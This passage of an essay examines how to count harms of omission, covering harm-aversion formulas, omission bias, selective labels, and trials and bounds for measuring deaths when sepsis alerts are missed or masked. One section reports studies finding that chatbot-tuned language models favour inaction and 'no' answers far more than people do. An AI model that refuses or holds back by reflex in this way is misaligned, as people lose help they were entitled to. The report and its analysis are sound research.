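Here a is the action taken, x the circumstances, y the actual outcome and ā the default action. The sum runs over every outcome y* the default might have produced, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. U measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. The "max" counts only cases where the default would have been better, so a benefit to one patient cannot cancel a harm to another.

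Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. For every 100 patients, the results are:

| | Survive | Live, but would have died untreated | Die, but would have lived untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80 | 30 | 0 |
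| Treatment 2 | 80 | 40 | 10 |

Both treatments give an 80% chance of survival. But of the 20 in every 100 patients who die on treatment 2, half would have recovered without treatment. Compared with no treatment, then, treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.4, while treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which equals the improvement in survival. Richens and colleagues prove that this equality always holds, so a system that maximises expected utility cannot prefer treatment 1.

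To create that preference, they subtract an extra penalty for harm:

V = U − λh

The weight λ is the system's *harm aversion*. At λ = 0, the system maximises ordinary expected utility. At λ = 1, a harm counts twice as much as an equal benefit, so treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

The penalty causes no extra deaths here because treatment 1 is just as effective. If treatment 2 were the only one available, a system with λ above 3 would choose no treatment, and 50 patients in every 100 would die instead of 20. Richens and colleagues also tried their method on doses of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, counting harm as symptoms worse than they would have been without the drug. With λ at 100, the best dose fell only from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. They found that a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while losing 2% of the drug's effect. Strong harm aversion therefore sacrifices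 little benefit when a safer option works almost as well, but it can sacrifice a great deal when the only alternative is to do nothing.

Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1. A patient who cares only about surviving has no reason to share this preference, since she doesn't know whether she is allergic or would recover on her own, and her chance of survival is 80% with either treatment. The case for treatment 1 must rest on the doctor's responsibility for the deaths that treatment 2 causes.

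### Choosing the default action

If the default is to do nothing, doing nothing has zero harm because the formula compares it with itself. A sepsis alert could then miss every patient on a ward and still count as causing no harm. If the default is treatment 1, withholding treatment has an expected harm of 0.3, because half of all patients would die untreated and treatment 1 would save 60% of them (0.5 × 0.6).

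Richens and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the default, and leave the choice to whoever is asking about harm. In their examples, when a doctor does nothing although guidelines call for treatment 1, the default is treatment 1. When a passer-by with no duty to the patient does nothing, the default is doing nothing, so the passer-by fails to benefit the patient but does not harm her. The default does not have to be what the agent was supposed to do. In another example, a doctor follows guidelines by giving treatment 2 and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. The default there is no treatment, so the doctor's action counts as harmful.

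Richens and colleagues also use the freedom to choose a default to answer a long-running dispute in philosophy. Suppose Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs that he would have enjoyed. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, so the counterfactual account seems to imply that Alice harmed him, when intuitively she only failed to benefit him. Ben Bradley used this kind of case to argue that moral philosophers should do without the concept of harm. Some defenders of the account, including Neil Feit, accept that failing to benefit someone can harm them. Richens and colleagues say instead that whether Alice harmed Bob depends on the default. If she owes him nothing, the default is that she keeps the clubs, and the harm is zero. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, and keeping them harms him.

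Either way, someone has to decide what Alice owed Bob. On Feit's view, this helps determine which harms were wrong, and on the other view it helps determine which omissions were harms. A hospital cannot use the formula to decide whether it should treat a missed case as harm, because the result depends on the default the hospital chooses.

For an alert system, the default can matter more than the size of λ. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the alert threshold is 5% when all harm counts equally.

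| Default | λ | Threshold | Best setting in the earlier sepsis example | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1 | 9.5% | Middle | 10 |
| Silence | 3 | 17.4% | Higher | 20 |
| Alert | 1 | 2.6% | Lower | 5 |

Harm aversion raises the threshold for sending an alert when silence is the default, because it gives extra weight to false alarms, but lowers the threshold when alerting is the default, because it then gives extra weight to misses. A hospital that has promised to warn staff of every suspected case could therefore take "do no harm" as a reason to send more alerts.

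A rival definition by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern has no default action and considers every alternative the agent had. Richens and colleagues object that it makes even treatment 1 harmful, because in their model 16 of every 100 patients die on treatment 1 but would have survived on treatment 2. That comparison may suit a doctor who can tell in advance which treatment will work for each patient, but most doctors cannot.

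### Three treatments in a circle

The tuberculosis example from Sawant and Stensrud targets a simpler version of counterfactual harm, which counts how many patients do worse than they would have on the current treatment. They invented these results for three options, with outcomes ranked from worst to best:

| Outcome | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Death within a year | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
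| 2. TB resistant to strong antibiotics | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3. TB resistant to weak antibiotics | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| 4. Latent TB | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Cure with side effects | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6. Cure without side effects | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

A trial cannot show how a patient would have done on the treatment they did not receive, so it can only give a range for the share of patients harmed. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics harm between a third and a half of patients and benefit the rest. The range is the same for weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever benefit is at least as likely as harm would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. Yet compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics harm at least two-thirds of patients.

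Sawant and Stensrud propose ranking treatments by expected utility instead. This avoids the circle because it gives every treatment a single score. It also doesn't require guessing what would have happened to the same patient on another treatment.

Defenders of counterfactual harm have a good answer to the circle. The simple version ignores how much each patient loses, so it counts going from a cure to drug-resistant TB the same as going from one form of TB to another. It also uses a different baseline in each trial. The formula from Richens and colleagues includes the size of each loss, and every treatment again has a single score if the default stays fixed.

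Under their rule, a harm-averse doctor makes a harmful switch between treatments only if it raises expected utility. A series of such switches therefore cannot return the doctor to the original treatment, even if the default changes to whatever treatment is current. But the rule can favour the status quo. If the six outcomes are worth 1 to 6 points, all three options average 3.5, and the doctor would stay with whichever came first. Two hospitals with the same evidence could then go on using different treatments.

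Expected utility has its own difficulty because its ranking depends on the numbers chosen. On one of Sawant and Stensrud's scales, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment last. On another, which treats latent TB as much less serious than the drug-resistant forms, the order is reversed. They acknowledge that a suitable scale could produce any ranking. This is a reason to state the values openly, but it does not make the rankings circular again. The deeper disagreement is about the two treatments with equal survival rates, which expected utility ranks equally unless it also gives weight to how patients die.

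### Omission bias

Psychologists have explained the belief that causing harm is worse than allowing it as a bias. *Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harmful actions more severely than equally harmful omissions, or to prefer inaction even when it leads to a worse result.

In a 1990 study, Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from flu. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate they would accept. Anyone who cared only about the child's survival should have accepted any rate below 10 in 10,000, but most answered well below 9. The average among these reluctant participants was about 5, and some would accept no risk at all.

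A parent who stops at 5 treats a death from the vaccine as about twice as bad as a death from flu, which corresponds to λ = 1. Reluctance to vaccinate fell sharply when Ritov and Baron told participants that the children killed by the vaccine would have died of flu anyway. Richens and colleagues' formula gives the same result, since it doesn't count those deaths as harm when the default is no vaccination. Many participants seem to have been worried specifically about killing a child who would otherwise have lived.

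Baron and Ritov report that other research has linked the bias to mothers' resistance to a real vaccine. That interpretation is disputed, including in a critique by Connolly and Reb, *Omission bias in vaccination decisions: Where's the "omission"? Where's the "bias"?* Not everyone judges causing harm to be worse than allowing it. In a different experiment, participants considered a tennis player who lets an opponent eat a salad dressing that will make him ill. Ten of the 33 participants thought it would have been worse to recommend the dressing than to say nothing as the opponent chose it. None thought saying nothing was worse, so most saw no difference.

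Language models can show a stronger preference for inaction than people do. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people on 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good. On questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing (404 Media, *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*).

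The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, reversing the question changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. Both biases may come from the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases strongly, while the raw model and a version trained on data from psychology experiments did not.

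These models are now old, and later work makes such results harder to interpret. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models on 20 dilemmas in 1.35 million trials, varying the question wording and answer order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning turned off showed the largest apparent bias, at −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. Almost all of it came from a preference for the word "no" and for whichever answer appeared last. GPT-5.6 Luna looked nearly unbiased on the usual test, but had a marked preference for affirmative verdicts, whatever words stood for "yes" and "no".

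In *OMIT the Action*, the test with the injured deer, "no" is always the inactive answer. A model counts as biased if it says "no" to both versions of a dilemma, so a model that simply favors the word "no" would appear to favor inaction. Across 218 pairs of dilemmas, the rate of omission bias ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. The researchers had also selected dilemmas likely to reveal the bias. The eight models averaged about 30% on these, but only 17% on a random sample from the larger pool. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the lowest rate, chose action in both versions of 23% of the dilemmas, more than any other model.

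### Does the bias discredit the moral view?

Some critics argue that the intuitions behind the moral view come from framing. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two plans for a disease expected to kill 600. When the researchers described the results as lives saved, 72% chose the plan that was certain to save 200, but only 22% chose it when they described the same results as deaths. If people dislike losses more than they value equal gains, killing may seem worse than letting die only because it looks like a loss. Kamm replies that it still seems wrong to run over one person to get five others their antidote, even though all six stand to lose their lives.

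Some of what the tests count as bias may also be principled. Someone could believe that it is wrong to order the death of an injured deer, but that nobody has to stop a friend from killing it out of mercy. She would say "no" in both versions of the dilemma without contradicting herself. The test counts this as bias because it defines consistency as favouring the same outcome both times, which assumes that the difference between doing and allowing does not matter. However, no moral view can defend changing a verdict because the answers appear in a different order.

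Ritov and Baron make a narrower claim about vaccination than the critics do. They call the reluctance to vaccinate an "overgeneralization" of the distinction between causing and allowing harm to a case where it is irrelevant, which leaves open that it is relevant elsewhere. In their experiment, the same child is at risk from both the vaccine and the flu, and the parent has a duty to protect her from both. Refusing a vaccine that kills 5 in 10,000 doubles her chance of dying without protecting anyone else.

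The same is usually true of a sepsis alert. The patient who might suffer from a false alarm also stands to gain if the alert is correct, and the hospital has a duty to protect her from both false alarms and missed sepsis. Giving extra weight to the harms of alerting would worsen her prospects. The case for treating harm caused as worse than harm allowed is much stronger when the risk falls on someone who had nothing to gain, such as a person outside the missile's path who is killed by the debris.

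## The case for counting only what a comparison can show

Someone has to estimate how many people a system harmed by not acting, whether or not harm caused should count for more than harm allowed. Many clinical trialists and statisticians who study cause and effect think such an estimate is a guess and should not count unless it comes from comparing similar cases with and without the action.

People who profit from a guess can also inflate it. A company selling a sepsis alert could count every sepsis death on a ward without the alert as a life the alert would have saved. Rhee and colleagues reviewed 300 sepsis deaths and thought that better care of any kind might have prevented only about 36, but the company's method would count all 300.

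Trials have contradicted some plausible guesses about alerts. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) describes two randomised trials of pop-up warnings about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. With the warnings, more patients in one trial got the recommended care, and doctors in the other more often stopped drugs that can damage the kidneys, but neither trial found that patients did better. At the non-teaching hospitals in the first trial, 15.6% of patients died in the group with warnings and 8.6% in the group without. Results for one subgroup can be a fluke, but a hospital that tracked only how doctors responded would have counted the warnings as a success.

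### Why ordinary records mislead

Years of patient records may not let a hospital do without a trial, partly because people often learn the outcome of a case only if someone acted on it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail. A judge finds out whether a defendant will return to court only by releasing him. If an algorithm would have released someone the judge jailed, nobody can check whether the algorithm was right. The released defendants are not a random sample either, because judges chose them, perhaps for reasons that were never recorded.

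This problem of *selective labels* is common. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical diagnosis, financial auditing and content moderation. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it as a graduate student advising a company that made small loans. The company could look up whether a borrower had defaulted when the AI system would have refused a loan that a human officer had approved, but it had no repayment record to check when the system would have approved a loan that the officer had refused.

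On a hospital ward, the missing outcomes are mostly those of patients whom nobody tested, and these gaps can make an alert look better than it is. The alert in the earlier example caught 40 of 50 patients with sepsis. Suppose the alert prompts doctors to test 38 of those 40, but they test only five of the ten it missed. The hospital's records then contain 43 cases of sepsis, of which the alert caught 38. Its detection rate appears to be 88% instead of 80%, because the records omit half of the cases it missed.

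Statisticians can try to fill in the missing outcomes from similar cases. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions for an exact answer. The records must include some outcomes for every kind of case, and among cases with the same recorded information, whether an outcome was observed must be unrelated to what it was. The second condition fails whenever a doctor tests the worse-looking of two patients with identical readings.

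Successful treatment also removes the evidence that an alert was right. If a nurse responds to a warning and the patient gets antibiotics before any organ fails, the patient may never meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert then counts as a false alarm. To look for this effect at King's College Hospital in London, Logan Ellis and colleagues compared how well death within 24 hours was predicted by a patient's age and by their haemoglobin level, which can reveal dangerous bleeding. Age was a much stronger predictor, while haemoglobin did no better than chance. They attribute the difference to doctors being able to treat bleeding but not old age. This deliberately simple test cannot prove that explanation, but a hospital that chose its warning system on such evidence would send doctors to its oldest patients instead of those who were bleeding.

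The reverse can happen when a prediction leads doctors to stop or withhold treatment. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* examines predictions that patients with severe brain injuries will not recover. If doctors withdraw life support because of such a prediction, the patient dies and the prediction looks correct, even if she would otherwise have recovered. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically that a model can harm a group of patients in this way without becoming worse at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. A triage system that wrongly classified some patients as beyond help could therefore cause deaths and still look accurate.

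Staff also notice many of the same signs as the software, and often act on them first. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained a model on billing data from 42.9 million hospital stays. The bills listed what doctors had ordered by the end of the first day, but no test results or vital signs. Given one patient who died in hospital and one who survived, the model assigned the higher risk to the one who died 89% of the time. A published model that used full medical records did so 95% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two models used different hospitals, but it suggests that much of what such software detects is the doctor's own suspicion. A blood test ordered in the middle of the night usually means that someone is already worried. If an alert fires for a patient whom the doctor was about to treat anyway, her survival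 doesn't show that the alert saved her, and she would not have been harmed if it had not fired.

### Randomising silence

*Masked alerts* remove some of these problems. The software computes and records each alert but does not show it to staff, so their response cannot change the outcome. Hospitals often test new software this way before using it, which researchers call a silent trial. Practice varies widely, though, and a review led by Adelaide University, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), found no clear guidelines. Masking alone measures accuracy, not benefit. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, a silent trial of software that examines tissue samples can show how well it performs on new cases, but not whether it would save pathologists any time.

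To measure the harm of not alerting staff, researchers have to show the alerts to some staff but not others and compare the results. They could randomise individual patients, but a nurse who sees warnings about half of her patients may start to watch the others more closely. Randomising whole wards avoids most of this problem.

*Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) sets out the plan for a trial on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The software raised an alert if a patient had two of three signs within 12 hours: low blood pressure, fast breathing or an altered mental state. The researchers hid the alerts on every ward for the first two months, then made them visible on five more wards every two months, in random order, until all 45 had them. This *stepped-wedge* design allows comparisons between wards in the same month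 and between earlier and later months on the same ward. *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) reports that significantly fewer patients died in hospital when alerts were visible.

The masked alerts identify the patients for whom a warning would have appeared, which helps because most patients never set off an alert and any benefit is hard to see in the average for a whole ward. But comparing only patients with alerts would leave out a harm described earlier, in which nurses who rely on a system pay less attention to patients it does not flag. A trial has to follow every patient on the ward to include that harm.

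In a stepped-wedge trial, researchers assume that the wards still waiting for the alert show what would have happened on the others without it. The main weakness of this design is that more wards get visible alerts over time, so researchers can confuse the alert's effect with the effects of other changes. The Saudi trial began in October 2019, and the covid-19 pandemic arrived partway through. Comparing wards in the same month guards against this only if the pandemic affected them all alike. The hospitals also ran a sepsis awareness campaign for all staff from the start. Staff on the masked wards may have been quicker than usual to spot sepsis, which would make the alert look less useful.

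Randomisation also avoids part of the selective labels problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, presents a design that randomises whether a human decision-maker sees an AI system's recommendation. Suppose loan officers working alone approve 600 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 540 repay. Officers with AI advice approve 650 of another 1,000, of whom 588 repay. Nobody knows how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid, but random assignment gives both groups about the same number of reliable borrowers, so the officers with AI advice must have wrongly rejected about 48 fewer of them. Researchers can therefore measure the difference in harm of omission without knowing the total harm in either group.

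This works only for decisions that someone carried out. If the AI system alone would have approved 100 applicants whom the officers rejected, those 100 might all have repaid or all defaulted. As D'Amour explains, the data then give only a range for how well the system would do on its own.

### Cases on either side of the threshold

Many hospitals find randomised trials too expensive or difficult, or have ethical concerns about them, but an existing threshold can sometimes serve as a substitute. At Stanford Hospital, a model from Epic scored each patient's risk of deterioration from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff received an alert when the score reached 65. A patient whose score peaks at 64 is much like one whose score peaks at 66, but staff are alerted only about the second. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo,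 Shieh and colleagues, 2024) compared about 950 patients whose scores peaked within seven points of the threshold. Because higher scores mean sicker patients, the study fitted a trend line on each side of the threshold and measured the jump between the lines at 65.

At the threshold, alerts reduced the share of patients who needed an emergency team, a transfer to intensive care or treatment for cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points, with a margin of error from one to 20. Without an alert, about ten more of every 100 patients at that level of risk needed such care. The estimated death rate was 0.4 points lower with an alert, but the margin ran from 6.4 points lower to 5.6 points higher, so the study does not settle whether the lack of an alert led to more deaths.

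The method works only if nothing else changes at a score of 65. Gallo and colleagues checked this by repeating the analysis on scores that the software had calculated without showing them to staff, and found no significant jump. The main limitation is that the result applies only to patients near the threshold. It can help a hospital decide whether to move the threshold a little, but it doesn't show whether an alert helps a patient who scores 90. At Stanford, each alert also prompted the nurse and doctor to meet and go through a checklist, so the estimate measures the combined effect of the alert and the meeting.

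### Before and after

Hospitals often switch an alert on for everyone at once, so they can only compare their results with those from before the alert. Simple comparisons of this kind can easily mislead. Suppose a hospital records 50 cases of sepsis and ten of those patients die, a death rate of 20%. It then introduces an alert, and doctors diagnose sepsis in another 50 patients with milder illness, whom they would previously have recorded as having ordinary infections. One of these patients dies, as would have happened without the alert. The death rate for sepsis falls to 11%, although the alert has saved nobody. Arabi and colleagues suspect that extra diagnoses of this kind explain some or even all of the benefit in earlier studies.

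It is better to forecast how many patients would have died without the alert and compare that with how many did die. Honeyford, Timney and colleagues (2025), in *Digital innovation in healthcare*, did this for four NHS Trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals. They counted deaths among patients with any bacterial infection that can cause sepsis, so that changes in how doctors diagnosed sepsis would affect the results less. After three of the Trusts introduced sepsis screening, the odds of death were 5% to 12% lower. Once the researchers allowed for existing trends and changes in the mix of patients, only one Trust still had a clear reduction, of 17%.

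Such a forecast assumes that earlier trends would have continued, so the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time can be mistaken for effects of the alert. For example, the fourth Trust introduced electronic patient records but no sepsis screening, and the same method gave a 27% increase in the odds of death. Some of that increase may be due to the new records, but it could also have an unrelated cause. The 17% reduction could likewise have a cause other than the alert.

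### Checking the silences

To find out how many cases a system missed, someone has to check the cases it did not flag, because comparing death rates does not reveal the number. A random sample is enough to estimate the total. The alert in the earlier example did not fire for 865 patients, ten of whom had sepsis. If reviewers examined a random 200 of the 865 and found two with sepsis, they would estimate about nine misses in all, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from two to 28.

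Reviewers can make the estimate more precise by concentrating on the patients the system is most likely to have missed. Suppose 165 of the 865 patients scored just below the threshold. Reviewers could examine all 165 and a random one in seven of the other 700, counting each miss in that random sample as seven.

Random audits depend on reviewers recognising a miss when they see one. They also work poorly when misses are very rare. A reviewer who checks 3,000 cases where the system did not act and finds no misses can conclude only that the rate is probably below one in 1,000. A platform with a billion posts could still have missed almost a million threats.

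Sometimes the only way to check an AI system's decision not to act is to act anyway in some of those cases. The file on a rejected loan applicant does not show whether he would have repaid, so to find out, a lender would have to give loans to a random few of the people it normally refuses. A hospital could similarly order blood tests for a random sample of patients who set off no alert. Even a perfect audit would show only how many patients the system missed, not which of them would have done better with an alert.

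### Asking experts

Expert reviewers try to answer that question by reading the notes of patients who died and judging whether different care would have saved them. This is often the only method available for a single death, such as Lorna's. There is only weak evidence that an experienced clinician can work out from the notes what would have happened. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a hospital committee reviewed the same records twice and was consistent about whether care had harmed a patient, but much less consistent about whether the harm could have been prevented. In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, a national review of English hospital deaths, reviewers were only moderately reliable even though they had training, a standard form and access to expert advice.

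Reviewers also know that the patient died. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* warns that this can lead them to blame an error for a death it did not cause, which would inflate the count. Patients who survived the same error would be a useful check, but a review of deaths leaves them out. The count may also be too low if nobody ordered a test, because the notes then contain no result to show that the patient needed treatment.

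### Between 20 and 120 deaths

Even a perfect trial can't show exactly how many patients died because their alerts were masked. Suppose a group of hospitals randomises patients between masked and visible alerts, and 12% die under masked alerts and 10% under visible ones. The net effect of masking is 20 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. But the number who died under masked alerts and would have lived with visible ones could be much higher, because visible alerts may also kill some patients who would otherwise have lived.

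| Per 1,000 patients | If alerts kill nobody | If alerts kill as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Die under silence, would live with an alert | 20 | 120 |
| Live under silence, would die with an alert | 0 | 100 |
| Die either way | 100 | 0 |
| Live either way | 880 | 780 |

Both columns give 120 deaths under silence and 100 with alerts, exactly as in the trial. The right-hand column is far-fetched, since it has alerts saving everyone who would have died and killing 100 others, but the death rates cannot rule it out. The figures of 20 and 120 are *bounds*, the lowest and highest values that the data allow. If p is the share of patients who die under silence and q the share who die with an alert, the share who die only because of silence lies between

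max(0, p − q) and min(p, 1 − q).

Gadbury and colleagues derived bounds of this kind in 2004, according to *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025).

A larger trial would measure the two death rates more precisely. With 1,000 patients in each group, the net effect per 1,000 could plausibly be anything from seven deaths caused by alerts to 47 prevented. With 10,000 in each group, the range shrinks to between 11 and 29 prevented. But even with a million patients, the number per 1,000 who die only because their alert is masked could be anywhere from 20 to 120, because no patient has both a masked alert and a visible one. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that data can determine the number exactly only in extreme cases, such as when everyone with the same recorded characteristics has the same outcome under one of the two options.

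More information about the patients can narrow the range. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 are so ill on arrival that 90 of them die without an alert and 80 die with one. Only 20 of them survive with an alert, so an alert can save at most 20. Among the other 900, 30 die without an alert, so an alert can save at most 30. The upper bound falls from 120 to 50. This is difficult in practice because the hospital must identify in advance a group in which nearly everyone dies.

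The other way to narrow the range is to make assumptions. In this trial, the number who die only because of silence is 20 plus the number alerts kill. If alerts never kill anyone, it is exactly 20. If separate safety studies suggested that alerts kill at most two patients in 1,000, it would be between 20 and 22. Those studies could detect a fatal reaction to an antibiotic, but they would probably miss a patient who died because an alert had called the nurse to another bed.

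Another common assumption is that patients who would do badly under one option tend to do badly under the other. This is plausible, because some patients are sicker than others, but by itself it lowers the upper bound only from 120 to 108. The bound falls much further if the two outcomes are closely linked. However, Sawant and Stensrud point out that no trial can test how closely they are linked, because nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient.

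How much this matters depends on how one counts harm. People who count all deaths equally need only the net figure of 20. The harm-averse formula from Richens and colleagues also requires the number of people whom alerts kill. If the default is silence and harms count twice as much as benefits, visible alerts score 20 per 1,000 better than silence if they kill nobody and 80 worse if they kill 100. A hospital cannot determine from the trial alone which is right, so anyone who gives extra weight to harm caused must rely partly on assumptions.

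The expected-utility ranking that Sawant and Stensrud prefer avoids the problem because it needs only average outcomes, which a trial can measure. These averages are enough to decide whether to switch an alert on. But if a patient died while the alert was masked, her family can't learn from them whether a visible alert would have saved her. The trial alone is consistent with any probability that it would have, from one in six to certainty.

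### Does demanding proof favour doing nothing?

Trials can take years, and a hospital waiting for results will usually leave its alert off. If unproven harm counts as zero, the calculation leaves out anyone who dies in the meantime because the alert was off, which makes restraint the default choice. Peltzman faced the same difficulty when Senator Nelson asked him to name the missing drugs.

This is a strong objection to treating a lack of evidence as evidence of no harm, but people who insist on comparisons do not have to do that. Researchers can show alerts on some randomly chosen wards and mask them on others, which tests leaving the system off just as much as switching it on. Patients on the masked wards get the care they would have had anyway, and in a stepped-wedge trial every ward eventually gets the alert. A hospital that already uses an alert could also mask it on randomly chosen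 wards to find out whether it helps, although this is riskier if nurses depend on it.

Until there is a trial, a hospital can record the harm of silence as a range. If it knows only that 120 of every 1,000 patients die without an alert, then silence could have caused anywhere from zero to 120 of those deaths. Entering zero would be as much an assumption in favour of silence as entering 120 would be in favour of a company's product.

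Randomising is much harder outside hospitals. A city cannot decide at random whether to intercept a missile, and a platform cannot ignore credible threats to see what happens. The platform could randomise borderline cases in which its reviewers disagree about whether to call the police, but that would reveal little about the clearest threats. A rule that only randomised comparisons count would therefore leave out some of the worst harms of omission, because a trial is unacceptable when failing to act could be so dangerous. Audits, expert review and estimates given as explicit ranges are weaker evidence, but using them is better than counting those harms as zero.

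## Do missing sepsis alerts cost lives?

Sepsis is one of the best conditions for estimating how many deaths result from missed cases. Hospitals record vital signs, treatment and deaths, and researchers have followed sepsis alerts across hundreds of thousands of hospital stays. The argument for the alerts is that they lead staff to give antibiotics sooner, and that patients who get them sooner are more likely to survive. If that is right, every missed alert lowers a patient's chance of surviving, and estimating the number of deaths requires knowing by how much.

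### The cost of an hour's delay

New York State requires its hospitals to treat sepsis promptly. In a 2017 study of 49,331 patients at 149 of those hospitals, Seymour and colleagues found that the odds of dying in hospital were 4% higher for each hour's delay in giving antibiotics. Wong and colleagues cite this study as evidence that early treatment saves lives.

In the emergency-department study described earlier, patients with sepsis waited 158 minutes longer for antibiotics when no alert fired. If each hour of delay raises the odds of death by 4%, that wait would raise them by 11%. If 10% of these patients would have died with faster treatment, about 11% would die with the delay, or about one extra death for every 100 missed patients.

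Delay alone may not explain the 4%, because patients who wait for treatment differ from those who don't. US hospitals report how often they complete SEP-1, a set of early tests and treatments for sepsis that includes antibiotics. According to CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle*, 11.9% of patients whose care met the standard died, compared with 16.1% of those whose care did not. But patients in the second group were more likely to have no fever, to be confused and to have another acute illness, all of which make sepsis harder to recognise. After researchers adjusted for demographics and existing illnesses, chance could explain the remaining difference. Bias can also make delay look less harmful than it is, because doctors hurry to treat the patients who look sickest, and many of those patients die anyway.

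The benefit of speed also seems to depend on where a patient falls ill. *Association of a Care Bundle for Early Sepsis Management With Mortality* (2020) linked several parts of SEP-1 to better outcomes in patients who came to the emergency department with sepsis. When sepsis began on a ward, only the use of broad-spectrum antibiotics was associated with lower mortality. The US government began measuring hospitals on SEP-1 in 2015, and the death rate was 20.3% in the two years before and 20.4% in the two years after. The policy did not change the trend in broad-spectrum antibiotic use, so we can learn little about the antibiotics from these death rates. But the rates do suggest that telling hospitals to hurry is not enough to save many lives.

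### Alerts that came after the doctor

The first version of Epic's sepsis model went into hundreds of US hospitals before outsiders had tested it thoroughly. A 2021 evaluation covered 38,455 hospital stays. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, in this evaluation, the model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis and 12% of its alerts were correct. These figures don't show how many of the patients it missed had sepsis that a doctor had already recognised, so a hospital can't conclude from them that the software was leaving two-thirds of its sepsis patients in danger.

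*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined this in 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its main measure of accuracy was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

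They then calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores. They took an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a doctor already suspected sepsis. (Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.)

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis patients flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
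| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that a doctor suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5% of all the patients had sepsis, so the early alerts were correct no more often than alerts for patients picked at random. One reason is that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, so its score rose after a doctor had started treatment. Another is that less information is available early in a stay. A simple model that ignored doctors' orders also became less accurate, but its drop, from 0.60 to 0.51, was smaller.

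Of every 100 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 79 at some point, but it flagged 59 of them only after a doctor had begun to act. An alert that staff did not need saves no lives, so switching the model off would probably have caused few deaths, even though counting correct alerts over the whole stay made it look valuable.

This result no longer describes the best available software. Epic released a second version in 2022, and Wong and colleagues found that its AUROC was 0.80 to 0.90 even when they counted only scores from before doctors suspected sepsis. Its correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the doctors, depending on the health system. If staff responded to every such alert at once and each hour of delay really raises the odds of death by 4%, these patients' odds of dying would be 5% to 24% lower. As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations used the new version,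 but more than 100 still had the old one.

Two groups of patients are missing from those figures. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the new model's scores during the first hour of care if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases. Their definition of sepsis also required a doctor to have ordered a culture and given antibiotics. The study would therefore not count a patient who died of sepsis nobody suspected as a miss, although such misses are the most likely to be fatal.

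### Alerts that staff ignore

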